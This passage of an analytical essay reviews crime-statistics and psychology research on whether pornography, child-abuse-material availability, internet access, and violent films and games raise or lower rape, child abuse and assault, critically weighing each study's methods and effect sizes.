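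Diamond and colleagues had no data on which individuals used pornography. They measured supply by magazine sales and, for later years, the share of households with an internet connection. Their explanation concerns a small number of men at risk of offending, but the study doesn't show whether those men bought the magazines or what they did afterwards. For the same reason, the later rise in recorded rape in Denmark and Sweden doesn't show that pornography made its users more likely to offend.

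### Adult pornography and child abuse material

For adult pornography, the records are good evidence against the claim that wide availability soon leads to a large rise in rape. Pornography became widely available in several quite different countries without such a rise. The records cannot rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Czech police recorded between 500 and 750 rapes a year in normal times, so a change of 10% would not stand out from the usual variation. Diamond and colleagues say that sex crimes did not rise in any of the countries studied. Kutchinsky's figures show an increase in Denmark and Sweden, which contradicts this claim unless the whole increase was due to changes in reporting.

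The evidence about CSAM is far weaker, although the press emphasised it more. A news item on the Czech study carried the headline *Legalizing child pornography is linked to lower rates of child sex abuse* (2010) and described such material as readily accessible from 1989. Possession was legal, but distribution remained a crime, and Czech authorities paid particular attention to material involving children. The study does not measure how much of it circulated or how many people saw it. Adult pornography became legal at the same time, so even if abuse did fall, the study could not separate the effects of the two.

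Researchers can't separate the effects of different kinds of sexual material in Japan either. The country had no specific law against CSAM between 1972 and 1995, so there was no legal change to study. The share of rape victims who were under 13 fell from 8.3% to 4.0%, but the market at the time mixed adult pornography, comics about fictional children and videos of real minors.

Diamond and colleagues support their claim about CSAM with a finding by co-author Petr Weiss that many people who abuse children are not attracted to children and use a child as a substitute for an adult. That finding counts against the claim, because if such abusers have any use for an outlet, it would presumably be adult pornography.

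Child sexual abuse can also fall steeply where CSAM is illegal. In the United States, cases substantiated by child protection agencies fell by 40% between 1992 and 2000, from about 150,000 to 89,500, according to a bulletin from the Office of Justice Programs. The bulletin presents evidence that the decline was real and probably had several causes. The Czech decline is much less remarkable given that a fall this large happened without legal CSAM.

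Diamond and colleagues also proposed testing whether abuse rose in the five to ten years after the Czech Republic banned possession of child pornography in 2007. But home internet access was spreading fast at the time, from under 6% of Czech households in 2001 to 30% in 2007, so any change in abuse after the ban would have coincided with a much larger change in access to pornography of every kind.

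## Did sex crime rise or fall when the internet arrived?

Home internet access reached some places years before others, so researchers can compare early and late places within one country. Four studies by economists use uneven or sudden changes in what people could do online, and their results conflict. *Pornography, Rape, and the Internet* (Kendall, 2006) found less recorded rape in US states where access grew faster. *Broadband Internet* (Bhuller, Havnes and colleagues, 2012) found more rape and other sex crime in Norway as broadband spread. *The Internet Effects on Sex Crime and Murder* (Nolte, 2017) found less child sexual abuse in Germany and no effect on rape. *When You Can’t Tube… Impact of a Major YouTube Outage on Rapes* (Gibbons and Rossi, 2020) found more recorded rapes in the United States after a two-hour outage during which traffic to a pornography site jumped.

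| Study | What changed access | Sample | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall | Faster or slower take-up of home internet | 50 US states and Washington DC in 1998, 2000, 2001 and 2003 | Nothing else that affects rape changed faster in the states that went online faster |
| Bhuller and colleagues | A public programme that reached some areas before others | Norway, 2000–2008 | The order of the roll-out had nothing to do with other local changes in sex crime |
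| Nolte | Distance from the telephone exchange | Small municipalities in western Germany, 1996–99 against 2005–08 | Distance affects crime only through broadband |
| Gibbons and Rossi | A YouTube outage on 16 October 2018 | 295 US police agencies, January 2017 to April 2019 | Nothing else unusual happened that day |

### American states

Kendall took his measure of access from a national survey that asked whether anyone in the household went online from home. The share rose from 29% in 1998 to 60% in 2003, but it rose much faster in some states than in others. It went from 24% to 65% in North Dakota, while in New Mexico it rose only from 28% to 47%.

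He first split the states into two halves by how quickly internet access spread. Between 1995 and 2003, recorded rape fell by 14% in the faster half and 6% in the slower half, while murder fell by about 30% in both. He then adjusted for age, income, policing, beer consumption and many other factors. In that analysis, 10 percentage points more internet access was associated with 7.3% less recorded rape.

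The result depends heavily on one adjustment. To separate the internet from technology in general, Kendall controlled for the share of households with a computer. He found that 10 points more computer ownership went with 6.4% more rape, nearly the reverse of the internet result. For households that bought a computer to go online, the two coefficients nearly cancel, leaving a fall of about 1%. It is hard to see why a computer without an internet connection would lead to rape, so the likelier explanation is that computers and internet access spread together. When two variables move together, a regression can easily produce a large positive coefficient for one and a large negative one for the other. Prostitution arrests in his data show the same pattern, with coefficients of −6.9 for internet access and +6.5 for computers.

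Kendall also found no significant relation between internet access and murder, robbery or assault. This counts against some other explanations for the fall in rape, such as a general fall in violence. But only robbery clearly differed from rape, because the margins of error for murder and assault include a fall as large as the one in rape.

His most interesting evidence comes from comparing age groups. Before the internet, teenage boys who lived with their parents had more trouble getting and hiding pornography than adult men, who could rent videos. If pornography substitutes for rape, the internet should have reduced rape most among teenagers. The fall in rape arrests with internet access was statistically significant only among males aged 15 to 19. However, the estimated fall among men aged 20 to 24 was more than half as large, and both estimates are too uncertain to show that the effect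 was larger among teenagers.

The teenage effect also looks suspiciously large. Each 10-point rise in internet access was associated with 29% fewer rape arrests among teenagers. Access rose by about 31 points over the period, so by simple multiplication the internet would have removed around 90% of teenage rape arrests. Even a smaller effect might not be due to pornography, because the internet also gave teenagers games, chat rooms and messaging, and a boy who spends his evenings on those has fewer chances to attack anyone.

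### Norway

Bhuller and colleagues linked internet use in Norway to substantial increases in reports, charges and convictions for rape and other sex crimes. They used the timing of broadband's arrival in different places as an instrument for internet use. The government wanted broadband to reach the whole country. According to What Works Growth's *How to evaluate case study*, it built the network through the state-owned company Telenor and gave about $50 million to projects that rural municipalities proposed. Funding was limited, so some places got broadband years before others.

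The political science blog Good Authority quotes figures from an early draft of the study, in which each extra percentage point of internet use was associated with 0.14 more rapes per 100,000 people. Internet use in Norway grew by roughly 50 points, which gives 7 extra rapes per 100,000, when the total was about 15. That would mean the internet caused about half of all recorded rapes, which is a large share to attribute to it, although the effect may not have stayed the same size over all 50 points. The draft's figure for child sexual abuse was 0.16, but Nolte describes the finished study as finding no effect on that crime.

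More recorded rape does not have to mean that men became more inclined to rape. Bhuller and colleagues distinguish three ways in which the internet could change the figures:

- **Reporting effect:** Someone who finds a support group online may decide to report an assault she would otherwise have kept to herself.
- **Matching effect:** Potential offenders and victims meet more or less often. Dating sites and chat rooms bring strangers together, while an evening at home keeps them apart.
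- **Direct effect:** People become more or less inclined to offend, for instance because of the pornography they watch.

The three multiply together:

**Recorded offences = meetings × chance that a meeting leads to an offence × chance that the victim reports it**

If reporting and meetings each rise by 10%, recorded offences rise by 21%, even if nobody has become more dangerous. Only the direct effect bears on whether pornography strengthens or satisfies a desire. Any effect of the time that an outlet takes up counts as matching.

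The data on charges and convictions help show whether increased reporting explains the rise in reported sex crime. If the internet had mainly encouraged people to report weak or doubtful cases, reports would have risen while convictions stayed flat. But convictions would also rise if people reported more well-founded cases, so the convictions show that the offences were real but not that they became more common. Bhuller and colleagues therefore also examined how victims reported offences and how the police investigated them, and found no sign that reporting explained the rise.

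Matching is harder to exclude, because a rape by a man the victim met online produces the same report, charge and conviction as any other. Bhuller and colleagues conclude that the direct effect on sex crime is positive and not negligible, "possibly" because people watched more pornography. The hedge is appropriate because the study has a good source of variation in internet use but no comparable one in pornography use.

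The roll-out was also not random. Municipalities that proposed projects early may have had more energetic local governments or faster-growing populations than those that waited. This would bias the result only if recorded sex crime also followed a different trend in those places for reasons unrelated to broadband.

### Germany

The German study has the cleverest source of variation in broadband access, the length of old telephone wires. West German engineers laid out the telephone network in the 1960s, with copper wires running from homes to a local exchange. The length of the wire didn't affect telephone calls, but DSL, the main form of broadband in the 2000s, worked only up to about 4,200 metres from the exchange. If two villages depended on an exchange in a third, the nearer one could often get broadband years before the other, because of a layout that engineers had chosen for unrelated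 reasons.

Nolte compared changes in recorded crime on either side of the 4,200-metre limit. He had figures on child sexual abuse for 970 municipalities and on rape for 505. His estimate for child sexual abuse is −0.059 (standard error 0.029), which is statistically significant at the 5% level. His estimate for rape is close to zero.

Something is wrong with the size of Nolte's estimate. Nolte measures coverage on a scale from 0 to 100 and crime per 10,000 inhabitants, so each extra percentage point of coverage goes with 0.059 fewer cases of child sexual abuse per 10,000 people. Average coverage rose from nothing to about 84% of households, which implies a fall of about 5 cases per 10,000. But the starting rate was only 0.96, so it could not have fallen that far, and it actually rose slightly, to 1.05. For the estimate to hold across the whole roll-out, the rate would have had to reach about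 6 per 10,000 without broadband, more than six times its earlier level.

Nolte's figure applies only to places whose access depended on the distance limit, so nobody should stretch it from 0 to 84, but it is hard to believe even for those places. After he adjusted for other characteristics, municipalities beyond the limit had coverage about 4.8 points lower than the others. Multiplying 4.8 by 0.059 gives 0.28 cases per 10,000, or almost 30% of the starting rate. If broadband affected only the households that could get it, about 5% of households must have accounted for nearly 30% of recorded abuse, and all of that abuse must have stopped.

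More likely, the method magnified a small difference in crime that came from chance or from something other than broadband. It divides the difference in crime between near and far municipalities by the difference in their coverage. The difference in coverage is so small that scaling the result up to full coverage multiplies any error about twentyfold. The difference in crime was only 0.28 per 10,000 people, or one recorded case every 25 years in a typical municipality of about 1,400.

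Other versions of the analysis also give implausibly large effects. The estimates range from −0.023 to −0.104, depending on how Nolte uses distance and which municipalities he includes. Even −0.023 implies a fall of 1.9 per 10,000 across the roll-out, twice the starting rate. The very edge of the main estimate's margin of error does include a believable effect, with full coverage reducing recorded abuse by about a fifth. So the study provides weak evidence for the direction of the effect and almost none for its size.

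Nolte also checked whether the near and far municipalities were already diverging before broadband. Between 1996 and 1999, recorded child sexual abuse grew by 0.14 per 10,000 more in the far municipalities than in the near ones. This difference was not statistically significant, which he takes as support for his design. But the standard error was 0.29, about as large as the 0.28 difference he later attributes to broadband, so he could easily have missed an existing trend big enough to explain his result.

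In an earlier draft, *Sex Crime, Murder, and Broadband Internet Expansion*, Nolte (2016) reached a much less reassuring conclusion from similar data and the same telephone network. Child sexual abuse fell in municipalities that had broadband, but both child sexual abuse and rape rose in neighbouring ones. He attributed almost half of the increase in recorded sex crime to broadband, much of it in rape and in offences involving illegal pornography. The main results of the 2017 paper do not include the effects on neighbouring municipalities.

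That omission could reverse the answer. The average German municipality has a radius of about 3 kilometres, so an offender can easily cross into the next one. The 2017 paper compares municipalities that share an exchange, and these are often neighbours. If broadband in one village led to offences in the next, the village with broadband would look safer by comparison, and an increase in abuse would appear as substitution.

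### Did abuse images replace abuse in Germany?

Nolte suggests that child sexual abuse fell because potential offenders used illegal pornography instead. Police recorded more illegal pornography offences where internet coverage was higher, particularly in 2007 and 2008. In Lower Saxony, more than 90% of these cases involved content related to children. Municipalities with larger increases in these offences tended to have larger falls in child sexual abuse.

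This evidence is more direct than the Czech evidence because it measures offences involving CSAM, but the estimated effect is again too large to be accurate. For 2007 and 2008, he estimates 0.104 more illegal pornography cases per 10,000 people for each percentage point of coverage, or almost 9 per 10,000 across the roll-out. The recorded rate for all sexual offences, including those involving pornography, was only 4.3. The link between illegal pornography and child sexual abuse within municipalities is also weak. Ten more pornography cases were associated with half a case fewer of child sexual abuse, and this was significant only at the 10% level.

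Nolte thinks the men who stopped were mainly relatives and acquaintances of the child's family. He bases this on the fact that police solved a smaller share of child abuse cases in better-connected places than in places beyond the limit, as would happen if fewer suspects were known to the victim. But abuse within families is especially likely to stay hidden, so the same pattern would appear if fewer of those victims told anyone.

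Even if his explanation were right, a fall in recorded abuse in one German village would have to be weighed against the harm to the children in the images.

### Why Norway and Germany could differ

The two countries' results for rape don't contradict each other. The draft figure for Norway, converted to the German scale, is 0.014 more rapes per 10,000 for each percentage-point rise in coverage. Nolte's estimate for Germany is 0.007, with a margin of error from −0.077 to +0.091, which includes the Norwegian figure. That range also includes much larger effects in either direction, so "no effect on rape" here means that the German study could not measure one. The starting rate of rape was 0.33 per 10,000, and the study could not have reliably detected a doubling of that rate after a ten-point rise in coverage.

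The studies disagree more seriously about child sexual abuse, but they measure different things. Bhuller and colleagues studied internet use year by year as broadband spread across a whole country. Nolte studied whether broadband was available, and compared two periods almost a decade apart in villages too small to have their own exchange. People in such villages may respond differently from people in towns, and the effects in the first few years of access may differ from later ones.

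Nolte suggests another reason, which is that Germans may already have had plenty of adult pornography on videotape, so the internet changed how they got it more than how much they watched. If adult pornography does increase rape, broadband would then have had less effect in Germany than in a country where tapes were scarce. This is a guess, because he has no data on tape use in either country.

A deeper problem is that broadband brings much more than pornography. ITIF (2020), a technology think tank, summarises research finding that Norway's broadband roll-out shortened the average job vacancy by 9% and reduced the share of firms with recruitment problems by 13%. It also led more Norwegians to invest in equity funds. Work and money can affect where people live, whom they live with, how much they drink and whether a woman can afford to leave a violent partner, and any of these could affect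 sex crime.

Kendall found that American states with faster growth in internet access had more marriages, more divorces and fewer teenage births. He reads this as evidence that the internet changed sexual behaviour. It is also a reason to doubt that pornography explains the change in rape, because so much else in people's private lives was changing at the same time. Most users' time online was also spent on other things. In an October 2003 survey he cites, one in four American internet users admitted to visiting a pornography site that month, for an average of 74 minutes.

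None of the three broadband studies measured what individuals watched, so their results reflect the arrival of the internet as a whole, including adult pornography, CSAM, dating, support groups and everything else online. The strongest evidence on that overall effect comes from Norway, and it points towards an increase in recorded rape. It is much weaker evidence for any claim about pornography specifically, and weaker still for one about fiction.

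### Two hours without YouTube

Studying an event that lasts only a few hours avoids some of these problems, because incomes and marriages do not change that quickly. YouTube went down worldwide from 9 to 11 p.m. Eastern time on Tuesday 16 October 2018. Traffic to Pornhub, a large pornography site, rose sharply during the outage. Gibbons and Rossi used crime records from 295 police agencies, which cover 6.4% of the US population, and counted each day from 9 p.m. to 9 p.m.

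Together, these agencies normally recorded 6.5 rapes a day. In the 24 hours from the start of the outage, they recorded about five more, an increase of roughly three-quarters. The extra rapes came after YouTube was working again. Gibbons and Rossi take this as evidence for pornography as the explanation rather than boredom, because boredom should have had its effect during the outage. They found no clear change in other crimes.

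But five extra rapes on one day are weak evidence. Of the 117 Tuesdays in the data, four had more rapes than the day of the outage, and YouTube was working normally on all four. Even if the outage had no effect, there was about a 4% chance that it would fall on one of the five Tuesdays with the most rapes. That is low enough to count as statistically significant, but large websites fail fairly often, and researchers who examined 25 such failures would expect to find about one result like this by luck.

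Some of the paper's statistics make the result look firmer than that. A regression with a separate term for a single day fits that day perfectly, so the standard margin of error leaves out the day's own random variation. Comparing the day with other Tuesdays avoids this problem. So do the permutation tests that Gibbons and Rossi also ran, in which a computer repeatedly assigns the outage to other dates.

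The proposed mechanism also doesn't easily explain so large an effect. Millions of Americans watch pornography every evening. If some extra viewing over two hours could raise rape by three-quarters, ordinary nightly changes in traffic should also produce large swings in rape. It is also odd that other sexual offences did not rise, since pornography that provoked rape would presumably provoke some lesser assaults. Gibbons and Rossi list three shorter YouTube outages in 2017 and 2018, and finding the same pattern across those would be far more persuasive than finding it on a single day.

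### When states restrict pornography

Recent American laws offer a better test in principle, because they restrict pornography and not the rest of the internet. 25 states have required pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults since 2023. In most of those states, Pornhub responded by blocking all visitors, including adults, but two of its largest competitors ignored the laws and stayed open.

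Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, followed the browsing of about 550,000 American adults from 2022 to 2024, comparing people in states that lost access with people in states that had not. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the most popular pornography sites:

- about 50 had always been on sites that never restricted access;
- 30 continued on the restricted sites through virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location;
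- 10 moved from restricted sites to unrestricted ones;
- 10 disappeared.

Closing the market's best-known site reduced total time by only about 10%. The data exclude private browsing, where much of the viewing may happen, so the exact split could differ for the whole population. But private browsing does not get round a block, and Brown and colleagues saw no shift towards other privacy tools after the laws took effect.

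A reduction that small makes any effect on crime very hard to detect. In Kendall's data, a state's recorded rape rate typically varied by about 9% around its own average. With that much variation, a simple comparison of 25 states with the other 25, using one year before the laws and one year after, would reliably detect only a change in rape of about 10% or more. If the change in rape is proportional to the change in viewing, a 10% cut in viewing could have an effect that large only if eliminating pornography would either end rape or double it. More years of data and better controls would help, but finding no change would still be weak evidence that pornography has no effect on rape.

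The average drop in viewing also doesn't show who stopped. People with a strong interest are presumably the most willing to install a VPN or look for another site, so the lost hours may come mainly from casual viewers. A law could then have almost no effect on the people most at risk of offending, and restrictions on a single AI system would have the same problem. Brown and colleagues discuss three other studies of the same laws, but those measure searches or website traffic rather than crime.

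The laws could still provide a better test of Kendall's claim about teenagers. They are meant to keep minors off pornography sites, and minors may find it harder than adults to pay for a VPN. If easy access to pornography reduced rape by boys aged 15 to 19, rape arrests in that age group should rise where the laws reduce their viewing, compared both with the same age group in other states and with older men in the same state. Researchers would first need to measure how much less the boys watch, because the browsing panel contains only adults.

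## Do violent films and games reduce violence or cause it?

Studies of the internet's arrival could not separate the effect of what people watched from the effect of everything else they did online. Research on violent entertainment can separate these better, because researchers know how many people saw a film on a given evening, and reviewers have rated how violent it is. This outlet is also not sexual, so orgasm can't explain any calming effect. On days when more Americans go to violent films, police record fewer assaults. Most of the drop seems to occur because the audience spends the evening in a cinema, and the violence on screen may itself slightly increase assaults.

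### A million more people at the cinema

Dahl and DellaVigna (2009), in *Does Movie Violence Increase Violent Crime?*, compared daily cinema audiences with recorded assaults in the United States from 1995 to 2004. They estimated audiences from ticket sales and took violence ratings from a website whose volunteers score films from 0 to 10. Films scoring 8 or more, such as *Hannibal*, counted as strongly violent, and those scoring 5 to 7, such as *Spider-Man*, as mildly violent. Weekend audiences for strongly violent films ranged from almost zero to over 12 million, depending on what studios had just released. The crime data covered 2.3 million assaults and threats, with the time of each, but left out the largest cities.

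In a simple comparison that adjusts only for the year, each extra million viewers of strongly violent films is associated with 3% more assaults. This comparison gives the wrong answer because studios release big films in summer and at holidays, when assaults are also more common. Once Dahl and DellaVigna controlled for season, holidays, weather and major television events, the estimate turned negative. They then used an instrument, predicting each film's audience from the number of people who saw it the following weekend. A storm that kept people at home for one night would hardly affect that prediction.

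| Type of film | Assaults from 6 p.m. to midnight, per extra million viewers | Assaults from midnight to 6 a.m., per extra million viewers |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly violent | 1.3% fewer | 1.9% fewer |
| Mildly violent | 1.1% fewer | 2.1% fewer |
| Nonviolent | 0.6% fewer (not significant) | 0.6% fewer (not significant) |

Assaults before 6 p.m., when few people are at violent films, barely changed. Dahl and DellaVigna calculate that violent films prevented about 1,000 assaults on an average weekend, or roughly one for every 10,000 tickets.

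If the films had only postponed violence, assaults should have risen later. Dahl and DellaVigna looked for a rebound on the following Monday and Tuesday, and again one, two and three weeks later, but found none. Of the 18 estimates for the later weeks, only one was statistically significant at the 5% level, and it showed a further fall in assaults. They would probably have detected a full rebound on any one of those weekends, but they might have missed one spread over many weeks.

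### Occupied, sober or aroused?

People rarely commit assaults while sitting in a cinema. Dahl and DellaVigna call this "voluntary incapacitation", and it is a clear example of an outlet that works by taking up time. They also checked whether it could explain how much assaults fell in the evening. A million people are about one three-hundredth of the US population, and a trip to the cinema fills about half the evening. If violence-prone people went to violent films as often as everyone else, a million viewers would reduce evening assaults by about 0.17%. The actual fall per million viewers of strongly violent films was 1.3%. For incapacitation to explain this, violence-prone people would have to be nearly eight times as common in the audience as in the population.

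Spending diaries support part of that. Households headed by someone under 30 were about twice as common at strongly violent films as in the population, and single men under 30 were about three times as common. The rest would have to come from the more violent members of each group choosing these films, but nobody measured whether they did. Some of the fall may come from potential victims being safely in the cinema.

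The fall in assaults after midnight needs another explanation, because by then the audience has left the cinema. Dahl and DellaVigna think these people had drunk less, since almost no American cinemas served alcohol. The effect was on average 1.5 times larger for assaults involving alcohol or drugs. It was also two to three times larger among offenders aged 21 to 24, who could legally drink, than among those aged 17 to 20. But their direct measure of drinking away from home showed no statistically significant fall. Assaults also fell on nights when people rented more violent films to watch at home, where they could drink as much as they liked. Sobriety is therefore probably only part of the explanation.

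To look for an effect of the content itself, Dahl and DellaVigna first estimated how much strongly violent films should have reduced assaults if only the audience mattered. They used the share of young men among people who rated each film online as a stand-in for the share of violence-prone viewers. The calculation for the hours after midnight has three steps:

1. Going from nonviolent to mildly violent films, the fall in assaults per million viewers grew from 0.60% to 2.05%, a difference of 1.45 points.
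2. Going from nonviolent to strongly violent films, the share of young men rose 1.72 times as much as it did going from nonviolent to mildly violent ones. The fall should therefore have grown by 1.72 × 1.45, or about 2.5 points, to 3.1%.
3. The actual fall was 1.9%, so about 1.2 points of the expected benefit were missing.

Dahl and DellaVigna suggest that strongly violent films aroused some viewers and so cancelled over a third of the fall in violence. Catharsis would have made the fall larger than expected. The evidence is weak, though, with a p-value of 0.08, and it depends on the assumption that violence-prone people choose films in the same way as young men in general. Dahl and DellaVigna also offer a more ordinary explanation, that a man might see a mildly violent film with his girlfriend and a strongly violent one with his drinking friends.

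Their conclusion is about a national average. *Advertising, Movies and Crime* analyses local markets separately and finds that violent films were associated with a fall in violent crime in some markets, a rise in others and no clear change in the rest.

### Games

Games may occupy people without keeping them sober, because players can drink while they play. Cunningham, Engelstätter and Ward (2016), in *Violent Video Games and Violent Crime*, compared weekly US sales of the 30 best-selling games with crime from 2005 to 2011. They used the games' quality as an instrument for sales, because good reviews raise sales but have no obvious link with crime. They found no sign of an increase in crime from violent games, and "perhaps a decrease".

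An earlier version, *Understanding the Effects of Violent Video Games on Violent Crime* (Cunningham, Engelstätter and Ward, 2011), used data from 2005 to 2008 and found small effects. A 10% rise in sales of intensely violent games was associated with at most 0.1% less crime, and the same rise for other games with at most 0.25% less. The paper attributes the difference to violent content, which would offset part of the benefit of keeping players busy. But gaming should have reduced crime mainly among people aged 15 to 30, who play much more than people aged 35 to 50. The estimates for total crime were similar in both groups, which suggests that something other than gaming explains at least part of the fall.

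Impink, Kielty and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in *Violent Video Games and Crime*, using data from nearly the same years. In the weeks after the release of a major game rated "Mature", crime rose by about 2% among adults and 8% among young people. Best-selling games rated suitable for everyone had no such effect. The increase did not appear in counties that ban alcohol sales, so they conclude that violent games raise crime only in combination with alcohol.

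That would fit the cinema results, but oddly, the effect was four times larger in the group too young to buy alcohol anywhere in the country. The main analysis also uses only 24 releases, and publishers chose the release dates for commercial reasons. The two studies cover the same country in nearly the same years and disagree about the direction of the short-term effect, so it is probably too small for either method to measure well.

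The release of *Grand Theft Auto VI* on 19 November 2026 will give researchers another date to study. The previous game sold more than 200 million copies, according to Newsweek's *GTA drops (literally)* (2026). However, like the YouTube outage, the release is only a single event.

### Effects over years

Any harm from violent entertainment might build up too slowly for studies of single weekends to detect. *Effects of Violent Media Content* (Lindo, Swensen and Waddell, 2022) tracked crime for years after the 2005 launch of *The Ultimate Fighter*, a US reality show about mixed martial arts. People in some counties were more likely to see the show because more of them already watched its channel, Spike TV, on Monday evenings. Lindo and colleagues used that earlier viewing as an instrument for exposure to the show, and controlled for the channel's popularity at other times.

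Crime fell in the more exposed counties from the month of the premiere and stayed lower for many years. The effect was clearest for assault. This is the best field evidence against a slow build-up of harm, but Lindo and colleagues can't say what caused the fall. Fans may have spent more evenings watching fights or learning martial arts. Watching may also have been cathartic, or the realistic injuries may have put people off fighting.

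Other researchers follow individual young people and measure aggression instead of crime. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth* (Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, 2020) combined 28 samples with about 21,000 participants and found a weak correlation of 0.059 between playing aggressive games and later aggression. If the participants were split into equal groups of heavier and lighter players, about 52% of the heavier players would be in the more aggressive half, compared with 48% of the lighter players.

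Many researchers still think the link is causal. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* cites several meta-analyses that connect violent games with more aggression, including one limited to long-term studies, but acknowledges that the typical effect "is not large". The two sides are therefore closer on the size of the effect than their public arguments suggest. They disagree more about whether such a weak association shows that games cause aggression, and whether it matters if they do.

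Research from 2025 and 2026 has not settled this:

- *Longitudinal reciprocal relationship between media violence exposure and aggression*, a 2025 study of Chinese schoolchildren, found links in both directions. Aggressive children seek out violent media, so part of the association is a selection effect.
- *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* (2025) found that boys who had watched violent television before starting school reported more aggression 11 years later. Differences between families that nobody measured could explain this.
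- *Habitual violent media exposure does not bias facial emotional processing* (2025) found that people who often watch or play violent media read facial expressions much like anyone else.
- Klingler (2026), in *Die Förderung von Aggression durch gewalthaltige Videospiele*, a review on a personal blog, found 58 randomised comparisons, most with methodological problems. Klingler concludes that the soundest ones show harm.

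One experiment avoids the selection effect. Kühn, Kugler and colleagues (2018), in *Does playing violent video games cause aggression?*, tested people before and after two months of playing no game, a nonviolent game or *Grand Theft Auto V*. They found no significant change in aggression.

### Why noise blasts can rise while crime falls

In many laboratory experiments, people who have just seen a violent clip or played a violent game give an opponent louder blasts of noise. Lindo and colleagues think these studies probably overstate the effect, but still find it credible. The effect is also compatible with a fall in crime, because laboratory experiments and crime studies compare different things.

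Hypothetically, a young man's chance of assaulting someone might be 10 in 10,000 on a night out in bars, 4 in 10,000 after a comedy and 5 in 10,000 after a violent film. A laboratory experiment comparing the two films would find that the violent one raises the risk by a quarter. A study of cinema audiences comparing the violent film with a night in bars, which is what he would otherwise have done, would find that the film halves the risk. Both results would be correct. Banning the violent film would reduce assaults if he went to the comedy instead, and increase them if he went to a bar.

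The experiments also differ from ordinary viewing. Students watch what the researcher assigns, often five to ten minutes of extreme violence without the rest of the story, whereas cinema audiences choose a film and see all of it. A noise blast is also a very mild form of aggression. The experimenter invites participants to use it, it does little harm, and they don't risk arrest. A student who turns the noise dial from 4 to 5 is slightly more aggressive but may be no more likely to punch anyone.

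### What applies to people who already want to hurt someone

Being occupied should make some people with harmful desires less violent. A man who gets into drunken fights on Saturdays is less dangerous on a Saturday he spends playing a game. Playing prevents no violence if he would otherwise be asleep, and a man who plans to attack his former partner can use an outlet and still attack her the next day.

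Dahl and DellaVigna expect other alcohol-free activities that attract young men, such as late-night basketball, to reduce crime by keeping them busy, as violent films do. An outlet with harmful content has an advantage over these activities only if it attracts people they would not. The cinema results give some support for such an advantage, because violent films seem to have attracted violence-prone people. But the nonviolent films most popular with young men also coincided with larger falls in assaults than other nonviolent films did, although these estimates are imprecise.

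Research on games also gives a reason to be cautious about what users say their outlets do for them. *Why do habitual violent video game players believe in the cathartic effects* argues that regular players feel better after a game and mistake their improved mood for reduced aggression. Someone who says that violent stories keep him from hurting people could be making the same mistake.

The findings on content are much harder to apply to AI outlets. Most people who watched *Hannibal* had no wish to do what its villain does, so the film was not an outlet for a harmful desire. These studies also did not measure sexual desire, which users of sexual outlets repeatedly reinforce or relieve. Violent role-play with a chatbot is even less like watching a film, because the user can choose the victim and direct the scene.

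As with national crime figures, the average can hide a harmful effect on a few people. Dahl and DellaVigna's figures work out to about 100 fewer assaults for every million viewers of violent films, but the result would be the same if the films had prevented 120 assaults and provoked 20.

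## Do people who use violent pornography or child abuse images offend more?

National averages can't show how an outlet affects the few people who already want to hurt someone, so other researchers compare individuals. Men who watch violent pornography report slightly more sexual aggression than men who don't. Among men caught with child abuse images who answer questions about their past, about half admit to a contact offence, but police catch few of them committing a new one. These comparisons are better evidence of which men use the material than of how it affects them.

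Users would offend more often than non-users even if the material had no effect, because the same traits lead men both to use it and to offend. In Seto's model, a high sex drive or an unusual sexual interest motivates offending, and it is also a reason to look for matching pornography. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 men in a group of 10,000 are hostile to women. Of the hostile men, 60% watch violent pornography and 5% commit a sexual assault, whatever they watch. Of the other 9,000, 20% watch it and 0.5% commit an assault, again whatever they watch. Then 39 of the 2,400 users commit an assault (1.6%), against 56 of the 7,600 non-users (0.7%). Users are more than twice as likely to offend, although the pornography had no effect. Even if it had prevented a quarter of the users' assaults, their rate would be 1.2%, still higher than that of non-users.

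The way researchers find offenders inflates the correlation. When police arrest a man for abusing a child, they search his devices and may find CSAM that would otherwise have stayed hidden. In surveys, men who are willing to report what they watch may also be more willing to admit to offences.

### Adult pornography and sexual aggression

*A meta-analysis of pornography consumption and actual acts of sexual aggression* (Wright, Tokunaga and Kraus, 2016) combined 22 studies from seven countries. People who used more pornography reported more sexual aggression. This held for men and women, in the United States and elsewhere, and in both one-off surveys and studies that followed people over time. The link was stronger for verbal than for physical aggression, and the general pattern of results suggested that violent content might strengthen it.

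*The Confluence Model of Sexual Aggression* (Saqib and Davidson, 2023) describes the overall correlation as small and says it was weaker in the studies that followed people over time, which are the better ones. Psychologists usually call a correlation of about 0.1 small. At that size, roughly 53% of the heavier users would be in the more aggressive half of a sample, compared with 47% of the lighter users.

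Ferguson and Hartley reviewed much of the same research seven years before Wright and colleagues, in *The pleasure is momentary…the expense damnable* (2009), and concluded that it was time to "discard the hypothesis that pornography contributes to increased sexual assault behavior". They objected that experiments used brief exposure, doubtful measures of aggression and college students. They also cited null results, including a 1986 experiment in which 42 men saw violent pornography, nonviolent pornography or neutral material ten times over four weeks. By their reading, the groups did not differ afterwards in aggression towards women or in their stated likelihood of committing rape.

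With about 14 men in each group, though, that experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference, of more than one standard deviation. Ferguson and Hartley also relied on American trends from 1988 to 2005, when the number of hard-core titles rose and rape fell in the national victim survey. Like the Danish and Japanese comparisons, these trends don't show what the users did. Their review gave good reasons to doubt that pornography causes rape, but discarding the hypothesis would take studies large enough to detect an effect if there were one.

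Their later meta-analysis, *Pornography and Sexual Aggression* (2020), is more cautious. It covers more than 50 studies, according to the University of Texas at San Antonio, where Hartley worked (UTSA, 2020). Nonviolent pornography was not associated with sexual aggression. Violent pornography was weakly associated with it, but Ferguson and Hartley could not tell whether the material made people more aggressive or sexually aggressive people were more likely to use it. Long-term studies provided particularly little evidence of harm.

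The main dispute is over the quality of the studies. Ferguson and Hartley found that studies following more of the recommended research practices tended to find weaker links, while studies that cited mainly work supporting their authors' own view (citation bias) tended to find stronger ones. This pattern would be expected if researchers' hopes had inflated some of the results. But rating studies for quality and bias takes judgement, and Ferguson and Hartley had publicly taken a side more than a decade before.

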